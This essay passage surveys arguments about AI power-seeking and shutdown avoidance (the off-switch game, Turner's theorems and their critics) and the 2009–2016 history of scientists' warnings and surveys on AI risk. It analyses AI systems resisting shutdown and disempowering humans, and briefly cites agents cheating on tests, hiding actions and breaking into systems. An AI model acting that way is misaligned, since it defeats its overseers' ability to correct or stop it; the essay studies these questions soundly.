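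Russell's coffee machine is certain of what it should do. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that uncertainty about human wishes can give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a machine wants to give its owner whatever she wants, and it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is 2, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets her decide, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the plan when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, for an average of 5. The machine does best by keeping the switch working, because it learns about the plan from her decision. It gains nothing from asking if it is already certain what the plan is worth to her, and it gains less if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly more than three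 times in eight, the machine does better to go ahead without her.

### A theorem about most goals

Coffee and chess are only examples, and a sceptic can point to other goals that a machine could reach by switching itself off. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, studied how general the pattern is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments where someone can shut a machine down, most goals favour keeping options open, even if the machine has no human-like instinct for power.

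A small example illustrates the main idea. A machine can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or keep running and choose later among three outcomes, such as painting a fence, baking bread or sorting mail. Nobody knows the machine's goal, so suppose that it ranks the four outcomes at random. Each is equally likely to rank first, and three of the four require the machine to keep running, so it will stay on 3 times in 4. If staying on allows n outcomes and shutting down allows one, the machine will stay on n times in n + 1, which is 10 times in 11 for ten outcomes and 100 times in 101 for a hundred.

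Turner and colleagues defined power as an agent's average ability to reach goals it might have. Thorstad gives their formula as

Power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V − R).

V is the total reward the machine can collect from its present position if it acts as well as possible. R is the reward for the present position, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average covers all the goals the machine might have.

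Suppose each outcome in the example has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the machine stays in whichever outcome it reaches. After shutdown, its power is 1/2, the average of a single reward. While it can still choose among three outcomes, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

The theorem applies to any set of rewards, not only random ones. For example, a machine that gets 10 for shutdown and 7, 2 and 0 for the other outcomes would shut itself down. But there are 24 ways to distribute these four rewards among the four outcomes, and only 6 of them give the 10 to shutdown. In the other 18, the machine stays on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, which is what "most goals" means in their theorem. If the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many redistributions of the rewards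 favour the choice with more futures as favour the one with fewer.

The proof applies to a simplified world with a finite number of situations, where the machine always has full information about its current one. The machine's goal assigns a reward to each situation, and it finds the best possible way to collect those rewards. In the small example, it must also give weight to later rewards. If only the next step mattered, it would compare shutdown with just the first moment of staying on, and would be equally likely to choose either.

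Real machines don't behave this perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained systems may be far from optimal. They extended the result to many other kinds of decision-maker, provided that someone can change their goals by adjusting a setting. The extended result still describes tendencies across many possible goals, so it can't establish what a particular machine will do. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar came closer to real training by arguing that a system that has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument was also mathematical and was not based on experiments with a trained system.

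### Counting outcomes

Thorstad devised a variation that reverses the theorem's conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown outcome with a region called Dreamland, where the machine can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If there are ten states in Dreamland and three outcomes outside it, and the machine ranks all thirteen at random, its top choice will be in Dreamland 10 times in 13. Most goals would then favour giving up all influence over the world.

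Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching machines about it. The defenders could also reply that any intelligent machine would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but it also undermines the original calculation, because if the number of outcomes a choice leaves open doesn't matter in Dreamland, it need not matter elsewhere.

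Dreamland doesn't affect Russell's argument, because a machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so there. Such a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal, no matter how many states it could reach by shutting down or staying on. Clark relies on the same point. Any goal that takes time is less likely to be achieved if somebody stops the machine early, and this is true whether or not such goals are common. But the argument applies only to machines that have such goals, and the theorem was supposed to show that most would have them.

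Thorstad also doubts that redistributing rewards reveals much about the goals machines are likely to have. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to rearrange his values so that he favours crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He got his values from his upbringing and his ability to learn, not at random. A machine that can learn, and that developers train reasonably well, may be no more likely than he was to end up with a random goal.

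The comparison supports Thorstad only if training is reliable enough, and a theorem that leaves out training can't show whether it is. Tests of whether language models try to avoid shutdown are more direct evidence.

### What random goals can predict

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that if an agent's desires were random, they would bias it toward some choices but not guarantee any. By Clark's account, there are biases toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that leave more choices later. There is no bias toward survival, and Gallow wrote that people should not give better than even odds that such an agent would act to promote its own survival. He also argued that taking power from humanity might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

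Tarsney obtained a result more favourable to survival by adding an assumption. Death leaves an agent with only one possible future, which is whatever happens without it. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could bring about the same future by doing nothing, and could bring about others by acting. Survival then offers everything that death does and more, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival. The assumption is a reasonable approximation but isn't exactly true, because an idle machine still uses electricity, and its owners may react badly if it has refused to shut down.

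In the general form of his argument, Tarsney compares positions by the futures they make available. If one position offers every combination of chances that another offers, and some further ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the first position also lets an agent do better than it could from the other, whatever its goals, as a large sum of money might, then practically every agent that maximises its expected success will prefer that position and accept some small risk to reach it.

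Gallow had objected that a similar definition makes the claim true but uninteresting, since the ability to get what you want is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would give something up to gain power. He admits that his definitions are demanding. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position includes everything the other offers.

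Choices of that kind can be impossible to rank by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one of them, after which the other three are equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a chance of one in six each. Whether A or B is better depends on the agent:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
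| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers A because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers B because it wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney used cases like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. He concluded that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may often predict little.

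Absolute power is an exception, because being able to choose any of the four outcomes is worth 1, the highest possible value, to both kinds of agent. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is much more informative about a machine with a good chance of controlling almost everything. It may reveal little about machines in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky. Whether the danger is serious thus depends partly on how large the gap in ability becomes, and on whether one machine or many have the advantage.

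Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves it to others to work out exactly when that happens.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

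Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in arguments about instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for existential risk depends on a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

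Bostrom moved in a single sentence from saying that something would be useful to an agent to saying that the agent would pursue it, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents that do pursue something may not go to extremes to get it. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but few people seek it by seriously harming others, and very few want to rule the world. Most people refrain because they find the prospect unappealing, not only because they would fail.

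Whether the comparison is reassuring depends on the machine's other goals. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of the other things he values, and a machine without comparable values would have no such reason. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine with very little concern for people might seek control over them. Its proponents need a separate argument, about how training goes wrong, to explain why a machine would have so little concern.

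Thorstad makes a similar criticism of how people use Turner's theorem. He argues that, at most, it suggests that a machine already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, and that it doesn't show machines would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Turner and colleagues went further and conjectured that optimal machines would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. The narrower conclusion still counts against the hope that people could always correct a dangerous mistake by shutting the machine down.

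The third claim would also be worrying even if it weren't true of most machines. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he doesn't claim that the chance is that high. His results concern agents whose goals are unknown, and he allows that real AI systems might predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power, or harmless if they gained it.

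### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later became a critic of his own theorem. In the online essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed a mistaken belief that programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try different actions and receive a numerical reward for good results, would go on to maximise that reward.

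The theorem treats the reward as the machine's goal. Turner came to think that, in practice, the reward mainly determines how training changes the machine, which may end up pursuing something else. The agent that learned to collect keys, for example, had been rewarded for opening chests. The mathematics remains correct, but counting possible reward functions doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce.

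Some readers of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disagreed. One commenter objected that some programs do search for the actions with the highest reward, as game-playing systems do when they look many moves ahead. Another argued that if a machine would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, people shouldn't expect flaws in the training to make it safe.

Turner also limited his essay's claims, which did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on tasks graded by their results, until the systems learned to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner evidently replied that this could be a very bad idea, but that it wasn't obvious it would lead to disaster by default.

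By 2026 Turner was much more alarmed. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he resigned that summer from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on alignment for more than two years, over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. At the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi in October, he put the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI at about one in three. Reports of the talk disagree about what the figure covers. NDTV Profit (2026) gives it as the chance of human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, with no date. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* gives it as the chance that AI will kill humanity within a decade, a considerably stronger claim. Turner added that the outcome depends on what people do next, and he considered trustworthy AI a solvable scientific problem.

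He said the estimate was intuitive and did not come from a formal model. To support it, he cited recent incidents in which AI agents had cheated in tests, hidden what they were doing and broken into companies' systems.

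## Early statements by scientists, 2009 to 2016

A panel of leading AI researchers considered the danger in 2008 and 2009. They had no incidents of the kind Turner cited to draw on, and on the whole they doubted that people would lose control of their machines. Six years later, several of them helped organise a meeting, or signed a public letter, about making sure AI systems do what people want.

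### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the study as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. The members were well-known researchers, such as Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the most prominent critics of warnings about AI, were also members.

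The panel divided into three groups. One discussed the pace of AI and whether people might lose control of it, another covered shorter-term problems such as privacy and crime, and the third covered ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

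In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they hoped to imitate the sense of responsibility of biologists who had recently halted some experiments because their field was moving so fast. But they wrote that the two situations were very different. AI researchers openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

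The group on pace and control read earlier work on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, large-scale loss of control and a "coming singularity", a point at which machines overtake people and change the world beyond recognition. They suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explain why scientists felt comfortable. Still, the panellists agreed that more research into checking what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that people could study how likely one was.

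The interim report is weaker evidence against the danger than the panel's list of members suggests. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and no probabilities, and they didn't explain the panel's scepticism. Their remark about disappointing progress is the best clue to the reasons for it. If the panellists doubted the danger mainly because AI was advancing slowly, they would have had to reconsider once it sped up.

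The panel wasn't unanimous. According to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), David McAllester, the head of a computer science institute in Chicago, told the theory-of-computing blog's writer afterwards that computers would definitely outthink people eventually, and possibly within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly. Chatbots have since come close to the first milestone. The blogger disagreed and believed that no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning. One reader compared this to the belief of some nineteenth-century chemists that nobody could ever make organic compounds in a laboratory.

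Horvitz had called the panel partly because of what people outside the field were saying. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that researchers would sooner or later have to make some kind of statement about intelligent machines. He said technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He may have been thinking of enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity.

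The panellists worried more about more immediate dangers. They agreed that robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would, and they discussed how criminals could use a program that imitates a human voice. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of data companies were collecting on people's lives.

### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, was one of the outsiders who took the more radical outcomes seriously. On 30 August 2011 he spoke in Copenhagen at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports physics research. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in the audience, wrote the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) that Tallinn had said he had no doubt people would soon create a machine more intelligent than themselves, that it might wipe them out, and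 that he wished more people would think about the risk.

Hossenfelder was not persuaded, though she said she knew little about the subject. She expected AI to take much longer, because a machine would have to run as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also thought that a really intelligent species would understand that life is precious and would not destroy it without a reason. When a reader raised the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, she replied that a machine with any sense would see the benefits of a diverse environment. The following year, Bostrom published his argument that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which directly challenges that hope.

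Huw Price met Tallinn in Copenhagen that same summer, when they shared a taxi. Price asked what he was working on, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. Price already knew the argument for an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so urgent, let alone someone with a successful career in software. Price was about to take up his chair at Cambridge, where he knew Martin Rees. Rees had been warning for years about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology, and Price thought he could bring the two men and their circles together.

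In August 2012 the website of the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) carried an early statement of the question, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). The article asks whether people should treat AI as a suspicious package that might blow up in their faces. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because people have some say over what goes into this package.

When the University of Cambridge announced the plan that November, AI was only one item on a list that included biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. None of the three founders was an AI researcher, and Price said he had no great expertise in the subject. The people he had met who worried about human extinction disagreed about its most likely cause. A Cambridge zoologist feared designer bacteria most and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. He admitted that he was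 no expert, and added that even experts do little better than chance in many areas.

### Whether an odd risk is worth studying

Price's main argument for the centre was that it would be "an additional danger" if significant risks stayed outside serious research because they sounded like science fiction. This argument did not depend on AI being the greatest danger. Scientists who avoid a subject because it sounds silly will not find out whether the danger is real, and the lack of research makes the subject look even less serious.

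Price's argument is a good reason not to treat scientists' silence as evidence of safety, but it would apply equally well to any strange fear. A post about the Cambridge plan on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, tested the argument with two other dangers. If astronomers disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would gladly pay to find out, but they would refuse to pay for a study of the global risk from summoning demons, because the chance is too small to justify any effort. The argument therefore works only for risks that are already plausible enough to deserve a first look.

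The post grouped machine intelligence with the asteroid because experts disagreed about it, and because a little study can teach people a lot about a danger that hardly anyone has examined. Price also proposed only a small effort, using "a little of our intellectual resources", and borrowed Tallinn's comparison of the work to wearing a seat belt. People buckle up even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse.

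Newspapers and broadcasters gave the centre a great deal of attention, much of it the kind Price hoped to avoid. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* included a picture of the robot from *The Terminator*, a film in which a computer system fights back against its makers, and quoted Price's hope of advancing the subject "in the respectable scientific community". Legge (2012), in *Will machines kill mankind?*, reported Price's warning for the *Independent* under a photograph of a robot playing the violin. Another headline used the phrase "Terminator centre".

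The film's machines are hostile, whereas Price had said that the danger didn't require malice. According to the Oxford post, editors use the Terminator anyway because they need an image readers will recognise, it is the best-known image of automation gone wrong, and the media copy one another. The post said these pictures encourage what it called the "silliness heuristic", the habit of judging from an idea's surface whether it is worth any thought. Its remedy was to lead people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, which could take a lifetime.

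### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk

In 2014 much more famous people took up the warning. That May, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in the *Independent*, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the new film *Transcendence* to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake.

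They reasoned that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had suggested, and might learn to outwit financial markets and manipulate political leaders. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and reply that they will leave the lights on. They could name only four institutes, all non-profit, that did serious research on the problem.

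Three of the four authors were physicists. Hawking had worked on quantum gravity, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. The physicists could speak with authority about what the laws of physics allow, which is the least controversial part of the argument. Only Russell had made his career in AI, and he had co-written the field's standard textbook.

They also weren't speaking independently of Price and Tallinn. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre (University of Cambridge, 2014), one of the four institutes the article mentioned.

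Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. It expanded his arguments about goals and power, and it reached far more readers than his academic papers had. He argued that control might take so long to work out that people should start well in advance. He didn't claim that AI was close to a breakthrough, or that anyone could predict when one would come.

That caution mostly disappeared from the public discussion. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence, and he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither gave a new argument. Musk had invested in AI companies and had probably seen more of their work than Hawking, but he wasn't an AI researcher.

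Some people who shared the concern thought the publicity was misleading. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) said that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that match people at most work, was unlikely within the next two decades, and expected it later than AI scientists tended to. It called for research to begin early on the grounds that the work would take several decades, as with managing climate change. It also rejected the idea that a machine would suddenly "wake up" and want to kill everyone, and argued that any deaths would be a side effect of something else the machine was doing.

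The correction had little effect on the newspapers. Five months later, in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, a *New York Times* report on the limits of real robots, Markoff (2015) still described Musk, Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates as alarmed about self-aware machines out to harm people. Gates had said that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

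At a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, researchers who built AI systems met people who worried about them. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge humanities research centre CRASSH, names Price's centre and the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, as the organisers and Tallinn as the funder. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without permission.

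The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how involved AI researchers had become in the subject. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel, were on the scientific organising committee. So were Russell, Google research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Mitchell spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

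A week later the participants and others published a letter. The version in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, including Horvitz, DeepMind's founders, and Tom Dietterich, who had served on the 2009 panel and was now president of the AAAI. The count soon rose to nearly 7,000, including many AAAI fellows, according to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a reprint in the AAAI's magazine. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* eventually listed more than 8,000.

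The 8,000 signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge, and that research on making it robust and beneficial was "both important and timely". The letter warns only of "potential pitfalls" and never uses the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", so signing it did not imply expecting machines to threaten humanity. A researcher whose only concern was safer cars could readily sign it. Etzioni signed it, although he thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was giving his field a bad name. Tegmark had circulated it partly to find common ground between people like Etzioni and people who feared superintelligence.

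The letter came with a longer, more specific document on research priorities, which divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that engineers have built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they asked for the right system. Security is protection from deliberate interference. Control concerns whether people can still fix a system after they discover that they built it wrong, which is close to what Wiener had worried about in 1960. The document also quoted Horvitz's questions about whether people might one day lose control of superintelligent machines.

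Funding followed within days. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. Researchers who had considered the subject embarrassing could now apply for grants to study it, which probably did more to make it respectable than any argument.

### Why opinion moved within AI

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, Selman recalled that in 2009 a panel he co-chaired had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Warnings of risk came from outside AI, and the panellists found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

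Selman's main reason was that after more than fifty years machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had developed many methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that somebody would supply a description of the scene. A planning program could work out how to move a cup from a table to a shelf, for instance, but only if a person first told it where the cup, the table and the shelf were. Robots couldn't find this out because they couldn't really see or hear. Selman gave the example of Stanley, the car that Thrun's team raced across the desert in 2005, which he described as driving around "blind".

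Once a program could recognise objects in a picture, engineers could feed the results into all those older methods, so one advance in perception could make many of them useful at once. Selman described a project in which a robot learned to recognise what people were doing from video, anticipated what they would do next, and planned sequences of hundreds of actions to help them. He expected that combining perception, learning and planning would be "a game changer".

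The turning point in computer vision had come in the autumn of 2012, shortly before the Cambridge announcement. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, the Toronto program missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. The Toronto program used a neural network, a large web of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Sutskever was among the guests in Puerto Rico.

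Selman pointed out that the core ideas behind such networks dated from the mid-1980s, but that the networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took their success as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that inadequate hardware had been the main obstacle to AI. He added that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks.

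Companies were also investing on a scale new to the field, according to Selman, who named Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu. In January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London company whose stated aim was to build general-purpose AI, for about £400 million, according to newspapers. People outside the field could dismiss a philosopher's interest in general intelligence more easily than Google's.

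Selman thought that some problems remained unsolved. He used an example from Etzioni, the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, but a computer needs some common sense to work this out. Language models now handle most questions of this kind, so one of the obstacles he named has largely gone.

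He also reported no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban the most dangerous ones. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous systems. He found safeguards more promising, such as limits on behaviour that engineers could prove a system would stay within, or a separate AI program to monitor the main one.

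Selman's reasons for the change all concerned what machines could do. Better image recognition made it more plausible that machines would one day surpass people, and it weakened scepticism based on slow progress. But it was not evidence about whether such machines would have goals that disregarded human interests, so a researcher could accept everything on Selman's slides and still think the machines would be easy to control.

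### The rejections and the replies

Andrew Ng had worked on neural networks and by 2015 was chief scientist at Baidu, so he had seen the same advances firsthand. He still compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is extremely distant, and perhaps also that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily to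 make AI more capable. He likened this to moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's answer deals well with the objection that the risk is far off, but less well with the worry that early work might be useless. Someone who tried to make aircraft safe in 1850 would probably have wasted his time. The signatories of the open letter claimed that researchers already had concrete things to study. Whether they were right depended on how much future systems would resemble those of 2015.

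In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) objected to Bostrom's suggestion that the danger might be a reason to delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar accepted that AI presents problems nobody can solve yet, but he distinguished problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. Engineers often begin a project before they know how to finish it. But people usually solve such problems because somebody works on them, and in 2014 Hawking and his co-authors had counted only four institutes working on this one.

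Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, answered.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Number of fellows |
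|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5 per cent of the answers supported his view. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

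Six weeks later Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, although he was one of the best-known scientists concerned about the risk. Bostrom too thought that superintelligence might well come later than most experts predicted. They wrote that the headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom's own survey of researchers, unlike Etzioni's, had included a question about harm.

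Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. Few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon, and a quarter rejected the premise that machines can surpass people, but the poll can't show how many of the other three quarters expected trouble. Since 113 fellows didn't reply, even the figures on timing may not represent the whole group.

Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer car accidents and medical errors. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down isn't ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a reason not to say that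 something will never happen, but it isn't evidence that any particular thing will, since scientists have also rightly dismissed many inventions.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about the risk by data. He did not defend his reading of the poll in detail.

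Another rejection came from a project that grew out of the 2009 panel. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the panel had raised more issues than one group could deal with, so he had persuaded Stanford University to host a report every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of his 18 proposed topics. He asked whether this was possible and how it might happen, and he wanted researchers to address people's fears even if those fears turned out to be unwarranted. He still expected delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to do more harm than the dangers that some people had raised.

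The project, known as AI100, published its first report in 2016. The report stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell was astonished. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before claimed in public that superhuman AI was impossible, and the report gave no argument for the claim, even though the field was progressing rapidly. He compared this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the real motive was a tribal wish to defend the field against what felt like an attack.

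On a more generous reading, the sentence means only that films are unrealistic. It begins with a comparison to the movies, and a "race" of robots is different from a very capable computer program. In that case, however, it rejects a claim that Price, Bostrom and Russell hadn't made.

### Who was qualified to speak

Etzioni had accused Musk and Hawking of reacting like the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell answered by listing people who had raised concerns and plainly understood computers, including Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The list refutes the charge that only ignorant people worry, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct, because Ng and Etzioni also understood computers.

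Several of the best-known speakers of 2014 were not AI researchers, and they made headlines more because of their fame than their expertise. Their lack of AI expertise matters more for some claims than for others. Hawking had no special knowledge of how soon anyone would build a superintelligent machine. But nobody was an established expert on whether a very capable machine would share human values, since nobody had built one. A philosopher who had studied that question for years might have had more to offer than an engineer who had never considered it.

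The warnings also came from a small, connected group. Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre and paid for the Puerto Rico meeting. Hawking, Musk, Russell and Tegmark all advised the centre, and Musk then funded research through the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found. Five statements from such a group are weaker evidence than five from people who reached the same view separately. The connections themselves are not suspicious, since people who share an opinion naturally work together.

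The sceptics, like the scientists they disagreed with, had connections and interests that could affect their judgement. Ng worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, and Horvitz's list of subjects for his hundred-year series of reports included the possibility that premature fear would slow valuable research.

The most informative testimony came from people who changed their minds. Selman had helped write the sceptical 2009 report, had no obvious reason to embarrass his own panel, and could say which developments had changed opinion. But his estimate of a "good fraction" of researchers is only an impression. Nobody seems to have asked the same researchers the same question in 2009 and again in 2015, so the size of the change is unknown.

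## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Computer scientists already disagreed about the danger in 1972, when Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good during the war, polled 67 British and American researchers. Among those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming.

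People may disagree about whether a given probability is "substantial" or "negligible", so later surveys collected percentages. These surveys give a better picture of the field than Selman's impression that a "good fraction" of researchers had changed their minds, and they cover harm, which Etzioni's 2016 poll left out. But their percentages can look much more exact than they are.

### Four groups of experts, 2012–13

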